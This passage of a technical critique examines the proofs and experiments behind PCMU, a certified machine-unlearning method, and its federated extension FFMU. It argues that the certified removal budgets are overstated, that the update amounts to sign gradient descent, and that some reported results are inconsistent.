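All of this applies to typical removals, because the 99.73% is a probability over random draws. Even under the proof's assumptions, some sets of B points may move the average further than R.

The paper gives no worst-case budget, but one follows from a short calculation. Suppose every example lies within distance D of x̄. The differences xᵢ − x̄ add up to zero over the whole training set, so the sum over the remaining points is minus the sum over the removed ones. The removed sum has length at most BD, and dividing by the number of remaining points gives

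‖x̄_r − x̄‖ ≤ BD / (N − B).

This stays below R as long as

B < NR / (R + D).

With N = 60,000, R = 0.233 and an illustrative D of 10, the budget is about 1,360. No better bound follows from D alone, because the removed points might all lie at distance D in the same direction, as identical copies of one unusual image would.

The comparison with 58,696 somewhat overstates the reduction in the budget, because the two numbers also assume different data. With σ = 0.1, a typical Gaussian example would lie 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the average, rather than 10. If every example lies at distance 10, then dτ² is 100 and the formula for random removals gives 43,369. So for data with the same spread, allowing arbitrary rather than random removals reduces the budget by a factor of about 32, because the movements caused by individual removals need not cancel.

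Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, study almost exactly this worst case in order to estimate an average when some of the data is corrupt. They call a dataset resilient if the average of every sufficiently large subset stays within a set distance of a common centre. A worst-case budget of B requires resilience for all subsets of N − B points, with x̄ as the centre and a distance below R. They show that data with limited variance in every direction is resilient, and that removing a small share of the points moves the average by at most a constant times the square root of that share.

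With the constant worked out, the movement is at most λ√(B/(N − B)), where λ is the largest standard deviation of the data in any direction. The corresponding budget is

B < NR² / (R² + λ²).

If λ were 0.1, as the PCMU paper's Gaussian assumption implies, this formula would give a worst-case budget of about 50,600. Even hostile removals could then hardly move the average. The assumption about σ therefore hides much of the damage that a non-random removal could do.

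Real images probably have a larger λ, because groups of pixels change together between a shoe and a coat, and their variation adds up in one direction. With an illustrative λ of 4, the formula certifies 202 removals, fewer than the bound based on D certifies. A developer can calculate both bounds from the training data and use the larger.

Zhang and colleagues state that their formulae and theories place no restriction on the distribution of the removals, and conclude that PCMU can also handle the removal of a whole class if its size is within the budget. Theorem 4 does not support this, because its proof treats the remaining examples as independent draws from a distribution centred on x̄. That assumption fails when a whole class, such as shoes, is removed.

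Removing one of ten equal-sized classes takes away 6,000 points, well within the supposed budget of 58,696. The average image then moves by one ninth of the distance between that class's average and the overall average. If this distance is more than 2.1, the average moves farther than the radius of 0.233.

The labels alone can break the certificate. Deleting class 10 lowers the average label from 5.5 to 5.0, while deleting class 5 changes it by less than 0.06. The numbering is arbitrary, so the developer could change the size of this shift by renumbering the classes. Theorem 4 omits the shift because it counts only the d dimensions of the images.

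In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues draw the points to remove uniformly from the training data. They consider this realistic because each example is equally likely to be the subject of a removal request. Their proof covers this case, which is much narrower than their statement about arbitrary removals. Sosnin and colleagues' weight bounds need no such assumption about which points are removed.

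### Why this version is impractical

Zhang and colleagues abandon the construction for a different reason. To calculate p_A and p_B, they would have to integrate over all noisy images and, for each image, over all noisy labels. Integrals over so many dimensions require a great deal of computation. They consider expressing the average label as a function of the average image, ȳ = H(x̄), which would leave only the integral over images.

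But H can assign several labels to one image, since two people might label the same garment a shirt and a coat. Its value can also jump between nearly identical images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can integrate it. This creates a problem for their Theorem 3, because its proof uses H to turn a function of images and labels into a function of images alone.

The obstacle looks avoidable, because the average image and label together form a list of 785 numbers and the smoothing theorem applies to any such list. The developer could add noise to all 785 numbers and count the results, as Cohen and colleagues do for images, without solving an integral or using H. The certificate would then limit the combined movement of the two averages, so the budget would no longer omit the labels. Zhang and colleagues say that sampling doesn't solve the problem, but don't explain why it would fail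 here.

A more serious problem would remain even with perfect probabilities, because the gradient at the average example is not the average gradient. Consider a model that predicts wx, with a single weight w, trained with squared error on the examples (x, y) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The weight w = 1 fits both perfectly. At w = 0, each example has a gradient of −2, so ordinary training increases w towards 1. The average example is (0, 0), and its gradient is zero for every w. Certifying that this gradient will stay at zero therefore provides no information about the gradient of −2 that ordinary training uses.

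Training on the average example would make the certificate apply to the model, since the model would depend on the data only through x̄ and ȳ, but the model would learn almost nothing. Shuffling the labels among the 60,000 images leaves both averages unchanged, so training would produce the same model from the shuffled data as from the correct data, and that model couldn't learn which pictures show shoes. Averaging the gradients of the individual examples keeps the connection between each image and its label, and the practical version of PCMU adds its noise to that average.

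## Smoothing the average gradient: the PCMU method used in practice

The second version of PCMU adds noise to the average gradient, so Zhang and colleagues can treat each coordinate separately and avoid the integrals that made the first version impractical.

### The algorithm

At each training step, the developer does the following:

1. Compute the gradient G(xᵢ, yᵢ) of the loss, with its T coordinates, for each example.
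2. Average these gradients to get Ḡ = (1/N) Σ G(xᵢ, yᵢ).
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of Ḡ, and round the result to −1, 0 or 1 with the first version's cut-offs, −σ²/2 and σ²/2.
4. For each coordinate, find the rounded value that is most probable under the noise.
5. Subtract that value, multiplied by the learning rate η, from the corresponding weight.

The third and fourth steps don't require any sampling. If g is one coordinate of Ḡ, the noisy coordinate is a normal variable with mean g and standard deviation σ. The three probabilities are therefore

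P(1) = Φ(g/σ − σ/2), P(−1) = Φ(−g/σ − σ/2), P(0) = 1 − P(1) − P(−1).

Call the largest of them p′_A and the second largest p′_B. The rounded value then stays the same as long as g moves by less than

R′ = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p′_A) − Φ⁻¹(p′_B)).

These probabilities are exact, so this radius has no failure probability, unlike the sampled certificates of Cohen and colleagues.

R′ limits the change in a gradient, but a budget has to count training points. Theorem 5 of the PCMU paper connects the two through R, the radius for the average example in the first version:

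R ≥ √T R′ / L.

L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the gradient can change. If an example moves by a distance r, its gradient changes by at most Lr. Zhang and colleagues insert this bound into the first version's budget formula, whose proof covers only random removals, and get

B′ = N − 36dL² / (T (Φ⁻¹(p′_A) − Φ⁻¹(p′_B))²),

where d is the number of input dimensions.

### The update is the sign of the gradient

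With the default σ = 0.1, the paper's formulas imply that the rounded value 0 is never the most probable, however small the gradient is. Zhang and colleagues don't mention this.

The probability of the value 0 is highest at g = 0, where it equals 2Φ(σ/2) − 1, and 1 and −1 each have probability 1 − Φ(σ/2). So 0 can be the most probable value only if Φ(σ/2) is greater than two thirds, which requires σ to be above about 0.86. At σ = 0.1, the band that rounds to 0 is only 0.01 wide, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, so most noisy values fall outside it. The probabilities at g = 0 are then 4% for 0 and 48% for each of the other two values.

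This contradicts the paper's reason for using σ² to set the boundaries. According to an appendix, that choice should give the middle region the largest share of the noise without letting it dominate. At σ = 0.1, the middle region has the largest share only if the boundaries are at ±0.043 or beyond, but the paper puts them at ±0.005.

Once 0 is out of the running, the most probable value is 1 for every positive g and −1 for every negative g. The update becomes

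w ← w − η sign(Ḡ).

This is sign gradient descent, a known training method in which each weight moves by a fixed amount and the gradient determines only the direction. With the paper's initial learning rate of 0.05, a weight moves by 0.05 whether its gradient is 0.000001 or 1. Among all steps that change no weight by more than η, this one reduces the loss the most, at least for very small η. It is also useful in distributed training because a computer can send one bit per coordinate instead of a full-precision number.

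In ordinary gradient descent, almost any deletion slightly changes the average gradient and therefore the weights. Taking signs is a sensible way to seek an exact removal guarantee because a sign can stay exactly the same when the average changes.

The noise makes no difference to the trained model for any σ below 0.86. Two runs with σ = 0.025 and σ = 0.3 should produce identical weights if they start from the same weights and use the same data in the same order. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy rises quickly as σ increases from 0.025 and then levels off. The update in the paper can't produce that pattern, so either the code differs from the formulas or something else changed between the runs.

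The search for good settings also included σ = 1. At that noise level, 0 is the most likely quantized value for gradients between about −0.19 and 0.19. Many average gradients probably fall in that range, so their weights would not change at all.

### The radius is the size of the gradient

The formula for R′ simplifies as well. Suppose g is positive and −1 is the runner-up. Then Φ⁻¹(p′_A) is g/σ − σ/2 and Φ⁻¹(p′_B) is −g/σ − σ/2. Their difference is 2g/σ, so

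R′ = (σ/2) × (2g/σ) = g.

For negative g, the same calculation gives R′ = |g|. This result holds at σ = 0.1 for every coordinate with magnitude below about 0.68. For larger magnitudes, 0 becomes the runner-up and R′ is below |g| by less than 0.005.

So the certificate is just the fact that a number keeps its sign if it moves by less than its distance from zero, and proving this doesn't require a smoothing theorem. Cohen and colleagues needed noise because they wanted a guarantee for a classifier whose decision boundaries nobody can calculate, but here the developer knows exactly where the boundary is.

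The noise does affect the published budget. Substituting 2|g|/σ into the formula gives

B′ = N − 9dL²σ² / (Tg²).

A smaller σ therefore gives a larger budget for the same gradient and trained model. Reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.025 divides the number of points that must remain by 16. As σ approaches zero, the budget approaches the entire dataset. This happens because σ, which the proof also uses for the spread of the data, cancelled out in the first version but does not here. A developer could raise the budget by reducing noise that has no effect on training.

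### The factor √T

The proof of Theorem 5 shifts every training example by the same vector δ. By the definition of L, this changes the average gradient by at most L times the length of δ. The proof takes √T R′, the length of a change of R′ in each of T coordinates, as the change needed to break the certificate. Breaking it then requires a δ of length at least √T R′/L.

But the certificate breaks as soon as one coordinate changes sign. A gradient change of length R′ is enough if all of it falls on that coordinate, so the argument supports only

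R ≥ R′ / L.

Suppose a model has 100,000 weights and the data affects the gradient of only one, while the other 99,999 gradients are fixed at non-zero values. A shift of R′/L can flip the one sign that depends on the data, but Theorem 5 would require a shift about 316 (√100,000) times as long. Adding more weights with fixed gradients would increase the supposed radius further without making that sign any more stable.

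The budget formula squares the radius, so the factor makes the number of points that must remain T times smaller. The table shows the effect for a dataset with N = 60,000 and d = 784, as in Fashion-MNIST. It uses the default σ = 0.1 and illustrative values of L = 1 and T = 100,000.

| Size of the gradient coordinate | Share of noise for the winning sign | Points that must remain, published formula | Points that must remain without √T |
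|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 0.07 | 7,056 |
| 0.05 | 67.4% | 0.3 | 28,224 |
| 0.01 | 52.0% | 7.1 | 705,600 |
| 0.001 | 48.4% | 706 | 71 million |
| 0.0001 | 48.0% | 70,560 | 7.1 billion |

For a coordinate of 0.01, the published formula gives a budget of about 59,993. By that formula, the developer could delete all but eight of the 60,000 images without changing this gradient's sign. Without the factor, there is no budget, because 705,600 images would have to remain, more than the dataset contains.

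The √T would be right if a shift in the data always changed all T coordinates by the same amount, because each would then change by at most L/√T times the length of the shift. A developer could check this by finding a separate Lipschitz constant for each coordinate. The radius would then be the smallest ratio of |g| to the Lipschitz constant across the coordinates. Zhang and colleagues don't assume or test for equal changes, which seem unlikely in a neural network because some weights respond to the data far more than others.

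*Fast Federated Machine Unlearning with Nonlinear Functional Theory* (Che, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), published a year later by largely the same team, restates the √T bound and the budget formula unchanged. It also repeats the conclusion that the trained model has the same gradients and parameters as a model retrained on the remaining data. It gives no separate argument for the √T factor. The NeurIPS page for PCMU has no correction attached.

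### Removing examples is different from shifting them

Dropping √T doesn't fully repair the theorem. Its proof assumes that every example shifts by the same amount, but a deletion leaves the remaining examples unchanged. The average gradient can also change a lot even if the average of the examples stays the same.

Suppose a model with a single weight w predicts wx and is trained with squared error. At w = 0, the gradient for an example (x, y) is −2xy. If the training set is (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the four gradients are −8, −8, 2 and 2. Their average is −3, so training increases w. Deleting the first two examples changes the average gradient to 2, so training decreases w instead, even though the average example is (0, 0) both before and after the deletion.

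The average example hasn't moved, so its movement is below any positive certified radius, yet the sign of the average gradient has flipped. Limiting the movement of the average example therefore can't certify that sign against arbitrary removals, whatever the value of L.

For random removals, a different argument recovers the formula without √T. Two examples a distance r apart have gradients that differ by at most Lr, so the gradients can't be more spread out than L times the spread of the data. If the inputs have standard deviation τ in each dimension, the total variance of the gradients is at most L²dτ². The average gradient of N − B random examples then has a variance of at most L²dτ²/(N − B). Applying the three-sigma rule to this average, as the first version does to the average example, gives

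N − B ≥ 9dL²τ² / R′².

This is the published condition without T, and with the measured spread τ in place of σ.

A developer could get a better budget for random removals by measuring how much each gradient coordinate varies across the examples. If a coordinate's standard deviation is s, the condition becomes N − B ≥ 9s²/g², which doesn't require L, d or T. With g = 0.01 and an illustrative s of 0.1, only 900 examples would have to remain. A large budget for random removals is therefore quite plausible for a single coordinate of this size, even though the published argument for it is wrong.

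The worst-case budget for one coordinate is also easy to find. The average has the same sign as the sum, and deleting the examples with the largest positive gradients turns a positive sum negative fastest. The developer can sort the examples by gradient and count how many deletions bring the sum down to zero. For 60,000 examples with an average of 0.01, the sum is 600. If no example contributes more than 1, any 599 deletions leave the sum positive. The count from sorting is exact for the training set and needs no assumption about who asks for deletion. However, it requires storing or recomputing every example's gradient, and training software usually returns only the average.

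### Every coordinate, at every step

All the budgets so far apply to a single weight at a single step. PCMU is meant to guarantee that the whole trained model will equal the retrained one, and the proof has to go step by step.

Both runs start from the same weights, one with the full dataset and the other without the deleted points. If all T signs agree at the first step, the weights are still equal when the second step begins, and the same argument applies at each step until training ends.

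If one sign differs at some step and η = 0.05, the corresponding weights in the two runs end up 0.1 apart. The certificates for later steps then no longer apply, because they require equal weights. The two models might still make very similar predictions, since one weight among 100,000 may hardly matter, but PCMU has no theorem about that.

The budget for the full run is therefore the smallest budget of any coordinate at any step. Zhang and colleagues train for 120 epochs (passes through the data) in mini-batches, small groups of examples that each provide one update. With 500 examples per batch, Fashion-MNIST takes 120 updates per epoch and 14,400 in total. At T = 100,000, the certificate has to hold for all 1.44 billion signs.

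Some of these gradients will be extremely close to zero. If the 100,000 coordinates at one step were spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, the smallest would typically be about 0.0000001. In the example from the table, the published formula gives no budget for any coordinate below about 0.00011, even with √T. So the developer gets a budget near 60,000 only by choosing a large coordinate, and the formula doesn't specify which coordinate to use.

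Small gradients also flip easily under random removals. If we remove 10% of the 60,000 examples at random and s is 0.1, each average moves by about 0.00014. With the coordinates spread evenly as before, about 540 of the 100,000 signs would flip at the first step. These numbers are illustrative, but a real network would avoid the problem only if it had almost no gradients near zero. Training tends to worsen the problem because it moves the weights toward values where the average gradient is small.

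The three-sigma rule also introduces failures, because a normal variable has a 0.135% chance of moving more than three standard deviations in a given direction. If all 100,000 coordinates only just met the condition, about 135 would still flip at each step. A developer can reasonably treat 99.73% as certain for one average, but not when a billion signs must all stay unchanged.

Gradients that are exactly zero cause a smaller problem. Some weights may have a zero gradient for every example, for instance because they feed a unit that no training image activates. The values 1 and −1 then tie, so R′ is zero and the formula gives no budget. But deleting examples leaves these gradients at zero, so the two runs agree if the code always breaks ties the same way. A developer could then safely exempt these weights from the formula.

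### Batches of 500

The theory averages over the full dataset, but each update in the experiments uses one batch. The appropriate N for a single update is therefore 500, not 60,000.

This makes a large difference to the worst case. If the 500 gradients in a batch average 0.01, they add up to 5. If one example can contribute up to 1, five deletions from that batch may bring the sum to zero, so the guarantee covers four deletions instead of 599. A worst-case budget has to allow for all the deleted points being in the same batch.

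Random removals don't avoid the problem, because they take examples from nearly every batch. When 10% of the data is removed, a batch of 500 loses 50 examples on average. Each batch's average gradient then moves about eleven times as far as an average over the full dataset would. In the earlier illustration, nearly 6,000 signs would flip at the first step instead of 540.

As in Sosnin and colleagues' proof, retraining also has to reuse the original batches, with the deleted examples removed and not replaced. If the batches were reshuffled, many signs would differ for reasons unrelated to the deletion. Zhang and colleagues don't state this condition.

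Batch normalisation, a common layer, also makes the gradient of each example depend on the others in its batch, because it rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and spread over that batch. The standard version of ResNet-18, one of the three networks in the PCMU experiments, uses this layer. Deleting one image can then change the gradients of all the others in its batch, so the developer can no longer treat the average as a sum of separate contributions. Levine and Feizi had to remove a similar dependence from the code for their partition method.

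### The missing Lipschitz constant

Calculating the published budget also requires L. The PCMU paper doesn't give L or a numerical budget for any of its experiments. The experiments delete up to 20% of the data, and in one test an entire class, but without L nobody can tell whether these removals were within the budget.

The formula squares L, so uncertainty about L matters a lot. In the example with a gradient of 0.01, L = 1 requires 7.1 points to remain. L = 100 requires 70,560, which leaves no removal budget even if we accept √T. The constant must also hold at every set of weights the model passes through during training.

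For the labelled data in Theorem 5, a finite L may not exist. The proof reuses the label function H and assumes that the gradient varies smoothly with the image, although the jumps in H were the reason for abandoning the first version. If two images are 0.01 apart, have different labels and produce gradients that differ by 1, L must be at least 100. If two identical images have different labels and different gradients, no finite L is large enough.

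Many networks have this problem even when the labels are consistent. ResNet-18, for example, uses ReLU units throughout, which pass on positive signals and output zero for negative ones. The gradients of the weights that feed a unit can jump when a tiny change to the image switches it on. A developer could use smooth units and try to calculate a bound on L, but such bounds tend to be very loose for deep networks. Measuring the gradients directly, as in the count of worst-case deletions above, avoids the need for L.

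### The convergence theorem

Zhang and colleagues also offer Theorem 6 as evidence that their training method converges. It has the form of a textbook result about gradient descent on smooth convex (bowl-shaped) functions. After k steps with a suitable fixed step size, the function's value exceeds its minimum by at most a constant divided by k.

The proof assumes that the smoothed and rounded gradient is differentiable and locally convex. But this function takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, so it is flat almost everywhere and the assumption fails where it jumps between values. The theorem also bounds the wrong quantity, because it is about minimising the rounded gradient, while training is supposed to minimise the loss.

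Sign descent with a fixed step size can fail to converge, even on a convex loss. Suppose the loss is w²/2, so the gradient is w, and the weight starts at 0.02 with learning rate η = 0.05. The first step moves the weight to −0.03 and the second moves it back to 0.02, so it alternates between these two values and never reaches the minimum at zero. Ordinary gradient descent with the same learning rate would converge, because its steps shrink with the gradient.

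In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues reduce the learning rate tenfold halfway through training and again at the three-quarter mark. That would shrink the steps of the final oscillation in this example to 0.0005, which may well be small enough in practice. Theorem 6 assumes a fixed step size, so it doesn't cover this schedule.

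## What the image-classification tests of PCMU show

PCMU might work in practice despite the gaps in its proof. Zhang and colleagues compared its accuracy and errors with those of a retrained model and found that the results were usually close. But they removed points at random in most of the tests, and a model left unchanged after every deletion request might match the retrained model just as closely.

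### The set-up and the main results

The experiments use a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, LeNet (an older small convolutional network) on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on SVHN, which has 73,257 training photographs of house-number digits. Zhang and colleagues removed between 2% and 20% of the training points uniformly at random and ran each experiment three times.

The tests measure error, the percentage of images that the model gets wrong, on three groups of images: the test set, the remembered data D_r and the forgotten data D_f. Accuracy is 100% minus the test error. Ideally, all three errors match those of a model retrained without D_f. The retrained model has never seen the forgotten images and makes more mistakes on them, so a low error on D_f is not in itself a good sign.

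| Dataset | Points removed | PCMU accuracy | Retrained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 88.34% | 88.50% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 88.34% | 88.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 64.33% | 64.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 64.33% | 63.29% |
| SVHN | 10% | 93.41% | 92.73% |
| SVHN | 20% | 93.41% | 92.59% |

Of the ten unlearning methods compared, PCMU came closest to the retrained model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 10% removed, the next closest method was about two points away.

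The comparison favours PCMU, though, because Zhang and colleagues tuned PCMU's settings but ran the other methods with their original authors' defaults. Some of the results for the other methods also look wrong. Certified removal was right on 77.70% of the Fashion-MNIST test images but wrong on 90.11% of the remembered training images, about the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. A mix-up of the training labels during evaluation seems more likely than a real effect. Two other methods, Fisher and Adaptive Unlearning, have the same accuracy and errors, to two decimals, in experiments at four different removal rates.

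PCMU took 802 seconds on Fashion-MNIST, all of it for training, while ordinary training followed by one retraining took 1,316 seconds when 10% of the data was removed. On SVHN the saving on a single request was smaller. PCMU took 2,566 seconds, while training and then retraining took between 2,784 and 2,851 seconds when 10% of the data or less was removed, and 2,561 seconds when 20% was. The advantage would grow with every further request as long as the certificate held, because PCMU spends no time on unlearning. Without a valid certificate, this is no advantage over an ordinary model that ignores deletion requests, which also spends no time on unlearning and took only 687 seconds to train on Fashion-MNIST.

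Zhang and colleagues also tried uniform noise and Laplacian noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. With 20% removed, accuracy fell to 86.16% with Laplacian noise and 86.86% with uniform noise on Fashion-MNIST, and to 61.77% and 62.17% on CIFAR-10. By the paper's formulas, all three kinds of noise should produce the same model, because they are all symmetric and the band that rounds to 0 is so narrow that the most probable value is always the sign of the gradient. If the code follows the formulas, these drops of 1.5 to 2.6 points from the Gaussian results are just variation between runs, which would be larger than any difference between PCMU and retraining in the table above. The paper doesn't report the spread across its three runs, so readers can't check this.

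A variant of PCMU that keeps the rounding but removes the noise matched the retrained model less well than full PCMU did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that PCMU does better because the certificates guide its training. A simpler explanation is that, without noise, any gradient between −0.005 and 0.005 rounds to 0 and its weight stops moving, while with noise the weight still takes a full step.

### The missing control

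Removing random points hardly changes the accuracy of a retrained model. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 88.18% after removing 5% of the data and 88.21% after removing 20%. The 48,000 images left after the 20% removal show the same ten kinds of clothing in almost the same proportions, so the network learns nearly the same thing from them. In the table, PCMU's accuracy on this dataset differs from the retrained model's by 0.16 and 0.13 percentage points, or 16 and 13 of the 10,000 test images.

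An ordinary model trained on all the data would probably have accuracy and errors in the same range. Zhang and colleagues evidently trained one, since they report its training time, but they don't report its accuracy or errors. Without those results, nobody can tell whether PCMU matches retraining because it removes the data's influence or because removing the data makes no visible difference.

*Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) includes such a control for certified unlearning methods on eICU, a collection of intensive-care records. One method's test score was 0.7472 before unlearning and 0.7465 afterwards, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The change was so small that one could hardly tell from the test score alone whether any unlearning had taken place.

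Very simple methods can also score well. In the *Deep Unlearn* (2024) benchmark, the method that best retained performance was training the original model for a few more epochs on the data to be kept, without explicitly trying to unlearn anything. It ranked third on how hard the resulting model was to distinguish from a retrained one.

*Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to increase the loss on the data to be forgotten, reached a test accuracy of 93.04% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the retrained model's 92.91%. But it still correctly classified 99.95% of the images to be forgotten, compared with 92.30% for the retrained model, so it had not forgotten them. Error on the data to be forgotten is therefore a much better test of unlearning than test accuracy.

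### Errors on the forgotten images

PCMU trains without knowing which images people will ask to remove, so its error rate on a random tenth of the training set should be about the same as on the rest. On Fashion-MNIST with 10% removed, the error was 10.71% on the forgotten images and 10.68% on the remembered ones.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images removed, PCMU's error was 37.68% on the forgotten images and 24.21% on the retained ones. This gap is about 13 points, while chance would typically produce less than one point with 5,000 forgotten images. The retrained model had a similar gap, 36.16% against 27.44%, because it had never seen the forgotten images. PCMU's error on the forgotten images is also close to its test error of 35.67%, so its results look like those of a model trained without them.

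A second check is that the error over all 50,000 training images can't depend on how they are later divided. When the errors on the two parts are weighted by size and combined, PCMU's overall training error on CIFAR-10 is 25.1% in the experiment that removed 8% of the images and 27.2% in the one that removed 20%. Yet its test accuracy is 64.33% at every removal rate except 15%, where it is 64.65%. These numbers can't all come from the same trained models.

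Zhang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The code may have left the forgotten images out of PCMU's training, or the two errors may come from different runs. If the code left the images out, the experiment compared two models that had never seen the forgotten data, so their similarity can't be used to assess a removal budget.

The CIFAR-10 results also conflict with the certificate. Suppose a model would stay identical after the removal of a random tenth of its training images. Those images would then be like test images to it, because training without them would have produced the same model. They are also a random sample of its training images, so its error on them must be close to both its test error and its training error. This is possible only if those two errors are about equal.

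For PCMU on CIFAR-10, the two figures were 35.67% and 24.21%. A gap this large means that removing a random tenth of the training images would almost always change the model, whichever images it was trained on. This assumes that the training and test images are equally difficult, which is roughly true for CIFAR-10. The argument is much weaker for Fashion-MNIST, where the gap was only about one percentage point.

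### Membership inference

A gap between training and test error also helps membership inference attacks, in which someone with access to a model guesses whether a particular example was in its training set, usually from how well or how confidently the model classifies it. The simplest version guesses "yes" whenever the model classifies the example correctly. On an equal mix of remembered and test images from CIFAR-10, this would be right about 56% of the time against PCMU, compared with 50% for random guessing.

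To test unlearning, researchers run such an attack on the forgotten data and on similar images that the model never saw. If the data's influence is gone, the attack should do no better than guessing. In *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, the attack was right 50.69% of the time against the retrained CIFAR-10 model and 55.04% of the time after unlearning by gradient ascent, a difference that had not shown up in test accuracy.

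Zhang and colleagues did not test PCMU against membership inference attacks. Later work on certified unlearning includes such tests. For example, *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method stays robust to these attacks.

Withstanding these attacks would not have been enough to confirm the certificate. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* that the attacks detect only the memorisation of individual examples. They would miss something general that a model learned from the deleted data, such as a tendency to confuse two classes, which it may still apply to new images.

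### Removing a whole class

In the hardest test of PCMU, Zhang and colleagues removed all 5,000 training images of one randomly chosen CIFAR-10 class, which made up 10% of the training set.

| Model | Accuracy | Error on remembered data | Error on the forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 58.91% | 28.23% | 100% |
| PCMU | 60.15% | 26.51% | 72.18% |

The retrained model gets every image of the forgotten class wrong because it was trained without any examples of that class. PCMU still labelled 27.82% of them correctly, or about 1,390 images. It came closer to retraining than the four other methods in this test, whose error rates on the class ranged from 29.51% to 60.32%. Zhang and colleagues present the result as evidence that PCMU handles class removal effectively.

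But PCMU is supposed to produce the same parameters as retraining, and a model that recognises more than a quarter of a class can't have the same parameters as one that never saw it. The retrained model in the table used ordinary training, but a model retrained with PCMU couldn't have learned the label without examples either. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the budget was at least 5,000 points. If it was, this result contradicts the claim that the certificate covers class removals. If it was smaller, there was no certificate for this removal.

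PCMU's accuracy of 60.15% is also strange. Training finishes before anyone asks for a deletion, so accuracy should have stayed at 64.33% whichever images people later removed. The training time was 926 seconds instead of 903, which suggests a separate run, but another run on the same 50,000 images shouldn't lose four points. It is also hard to see why a model that is wrong on about a quarter of its training images would be wrong on 72% of one class if it had trained normally on all ten. Information about the deletion request may have affected the training.

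### How to test the certificate directly

All the published results compare accuracy, errors and running times. Zhang and colleagues report no values of the certified radius R′ or the budget B′, and they never compare PCMU's weights with those of a model retrained on the remaining data. There seem to be no independent replications of PCMU and no later benchmarks that include it. The federated follow-up by Che and colleagues builds on the method without testing this claim separately.

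A developer could test the certificate directly by training PCMU on the full dataset, recording the initial weights and batch order, and calculating B′ before choosing which points to delete. They would then delete no more than B′ points and retrain from the same initial weights, keeping each batch the same except for the deleted points. If any final weight differs between the two runs, the certificate has failed for that removal.

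The comparison needs a control run with nothing deleted, because some calculations on graphics processors vary slightly from run to run. If the weights differ in the control run, the developer has to make the code repeatable before testing any deletions. Logging the update signs at every step would also help the developer find when the two runs first diverge.

The weights have to be exactly equal, as PCMU guarantees, because a small distance between them would be a weaker result. Goel and colleagues prove that two networks can be arbitrarily close in both weights and test error and still differ greatly in fairness or in resistance to altered inputs.

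The deletions should include random points, a whole class and the examples with the largest gradients. Goel and colleagues' Interclass Confusion test is another useful case. The developer takes an equal number of training images from each of two classes, swaps their labels, trains on the altered dataset and then requests the removal of the mislabelled images. Retraining without those images removes the source of the confusion, so if PCMU's model still confuses the two classes, its weights still depend on the removed images. For class removal, *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) argues that removing random classes can be too easy, and recommends choosing classes that resemble those in the tasks the model will later be used for.

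Confirming the certificate would take far more work than refuting it. The proof allows random removals to fail 0.27% of the time, so one failure in a few runs would be strong evidence against the certificate. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99.73% of removals succeed, the developer would need about 1,100 retrainings without a failure. At 802 seconds each, that would take about ten days of computing on Fashion-MNIST.

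The first step takes much less computation to check. The developer only has to compare the signs of the first batch's average gradient with and without the deleted points, which needs no retraining and should take seconds.

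## FFMU: extending the certificate to federated training

PCMU needs all the training data in one place. In federated learning, users keep their data on their own devices and send a server only model updates. Che and colleagues adapted PCMU to this setting with FFMU (Fast Federated Machine Unlearning), which trains one shared model and takes no extra time to handle later deletion requests. Their main theorem bounds how far the shared model can be from the users' local models, but it doesn't compare the shared model with one retrained after a deletion.

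### A round of federated training

In federated averaging, the usual method, the server sends the current weights to the users' devices. Each device trains for a while on its own data and returns its new weights W_k. The server then computes the average

W = Σ (N_k/N) W_k,

where device k holds N_k of the N training examples, and sends the result out for the next round. A user with twice as much data therefore counts twice as much.

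*Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) distinguishes between requests to delete some examples, everything that one client (a participating device or organisation) contributed, and a class whose examples may be spread over many clients. A budget counted in points covers the first kind of request, and a budget counted in users covers the second.

Retraining a federated model is harder than retraining a centralised one because the server needs the clients' help. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026) points out that all the remaining clients must be available, but some may be offline or may have stopped using the service.

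*Federated Unlearning Over Wireless Networks* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts FedEraser, a shortcut for full retraining, to mobile networks. The server stores every user's past updates. After one user leaves, the others compute new updates, and the server rescales each new update to the length of the corresponding old one. This takes fewer rounds than full retraining but only approximates it, and the remaining users still have to take part. With a valid budget, the server wouldn't need to contact any users.

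### What the server can compute

PCMU's update requires the average gradient over all training examples, which the server can compute without seeing any images. If each device k sends the average gradient Ḡ_k of its own N_k examples, the server can compute Σ (N_k/N) Ḡ_k, which is exactly the average over all N examples. Che and colleagues are therefore only partly right to consider it impossible to run PCMU on the server when privacy rules keep the training data on the devices.

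The server can't calculate PCMU's budget in data points, though. The calculation requires knowing how much the gradients of individual examples vary, or how many deletions would bring their sum to zero, and only the devices can measure either of these.

Devices usually take many training steps between messages to reduce communication, which creates a practical obstacle. In the FFMU experiments, each device makes two passes over its data per round in batches of 50. If the 60,000 Fashion-MNIST images were spread evenly over the 100 devices, each device would hold 600 images and take 24 steps per round. The change it reports would then not be a gradient at the shared weights, because every step after the first starts from weights the device has already changed.

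### The algorithm

Each device computes its gradient Ḡ_k, adds Gaussian noise and rounds every coordinate to −1, 0 or 1, as in PCMU. This gives it a local model. The server averages the local gradients,

Ḡ = (Ḡ₁ + ... + Ḡ_K)/K,

and applies the same noise and rounding to the result.

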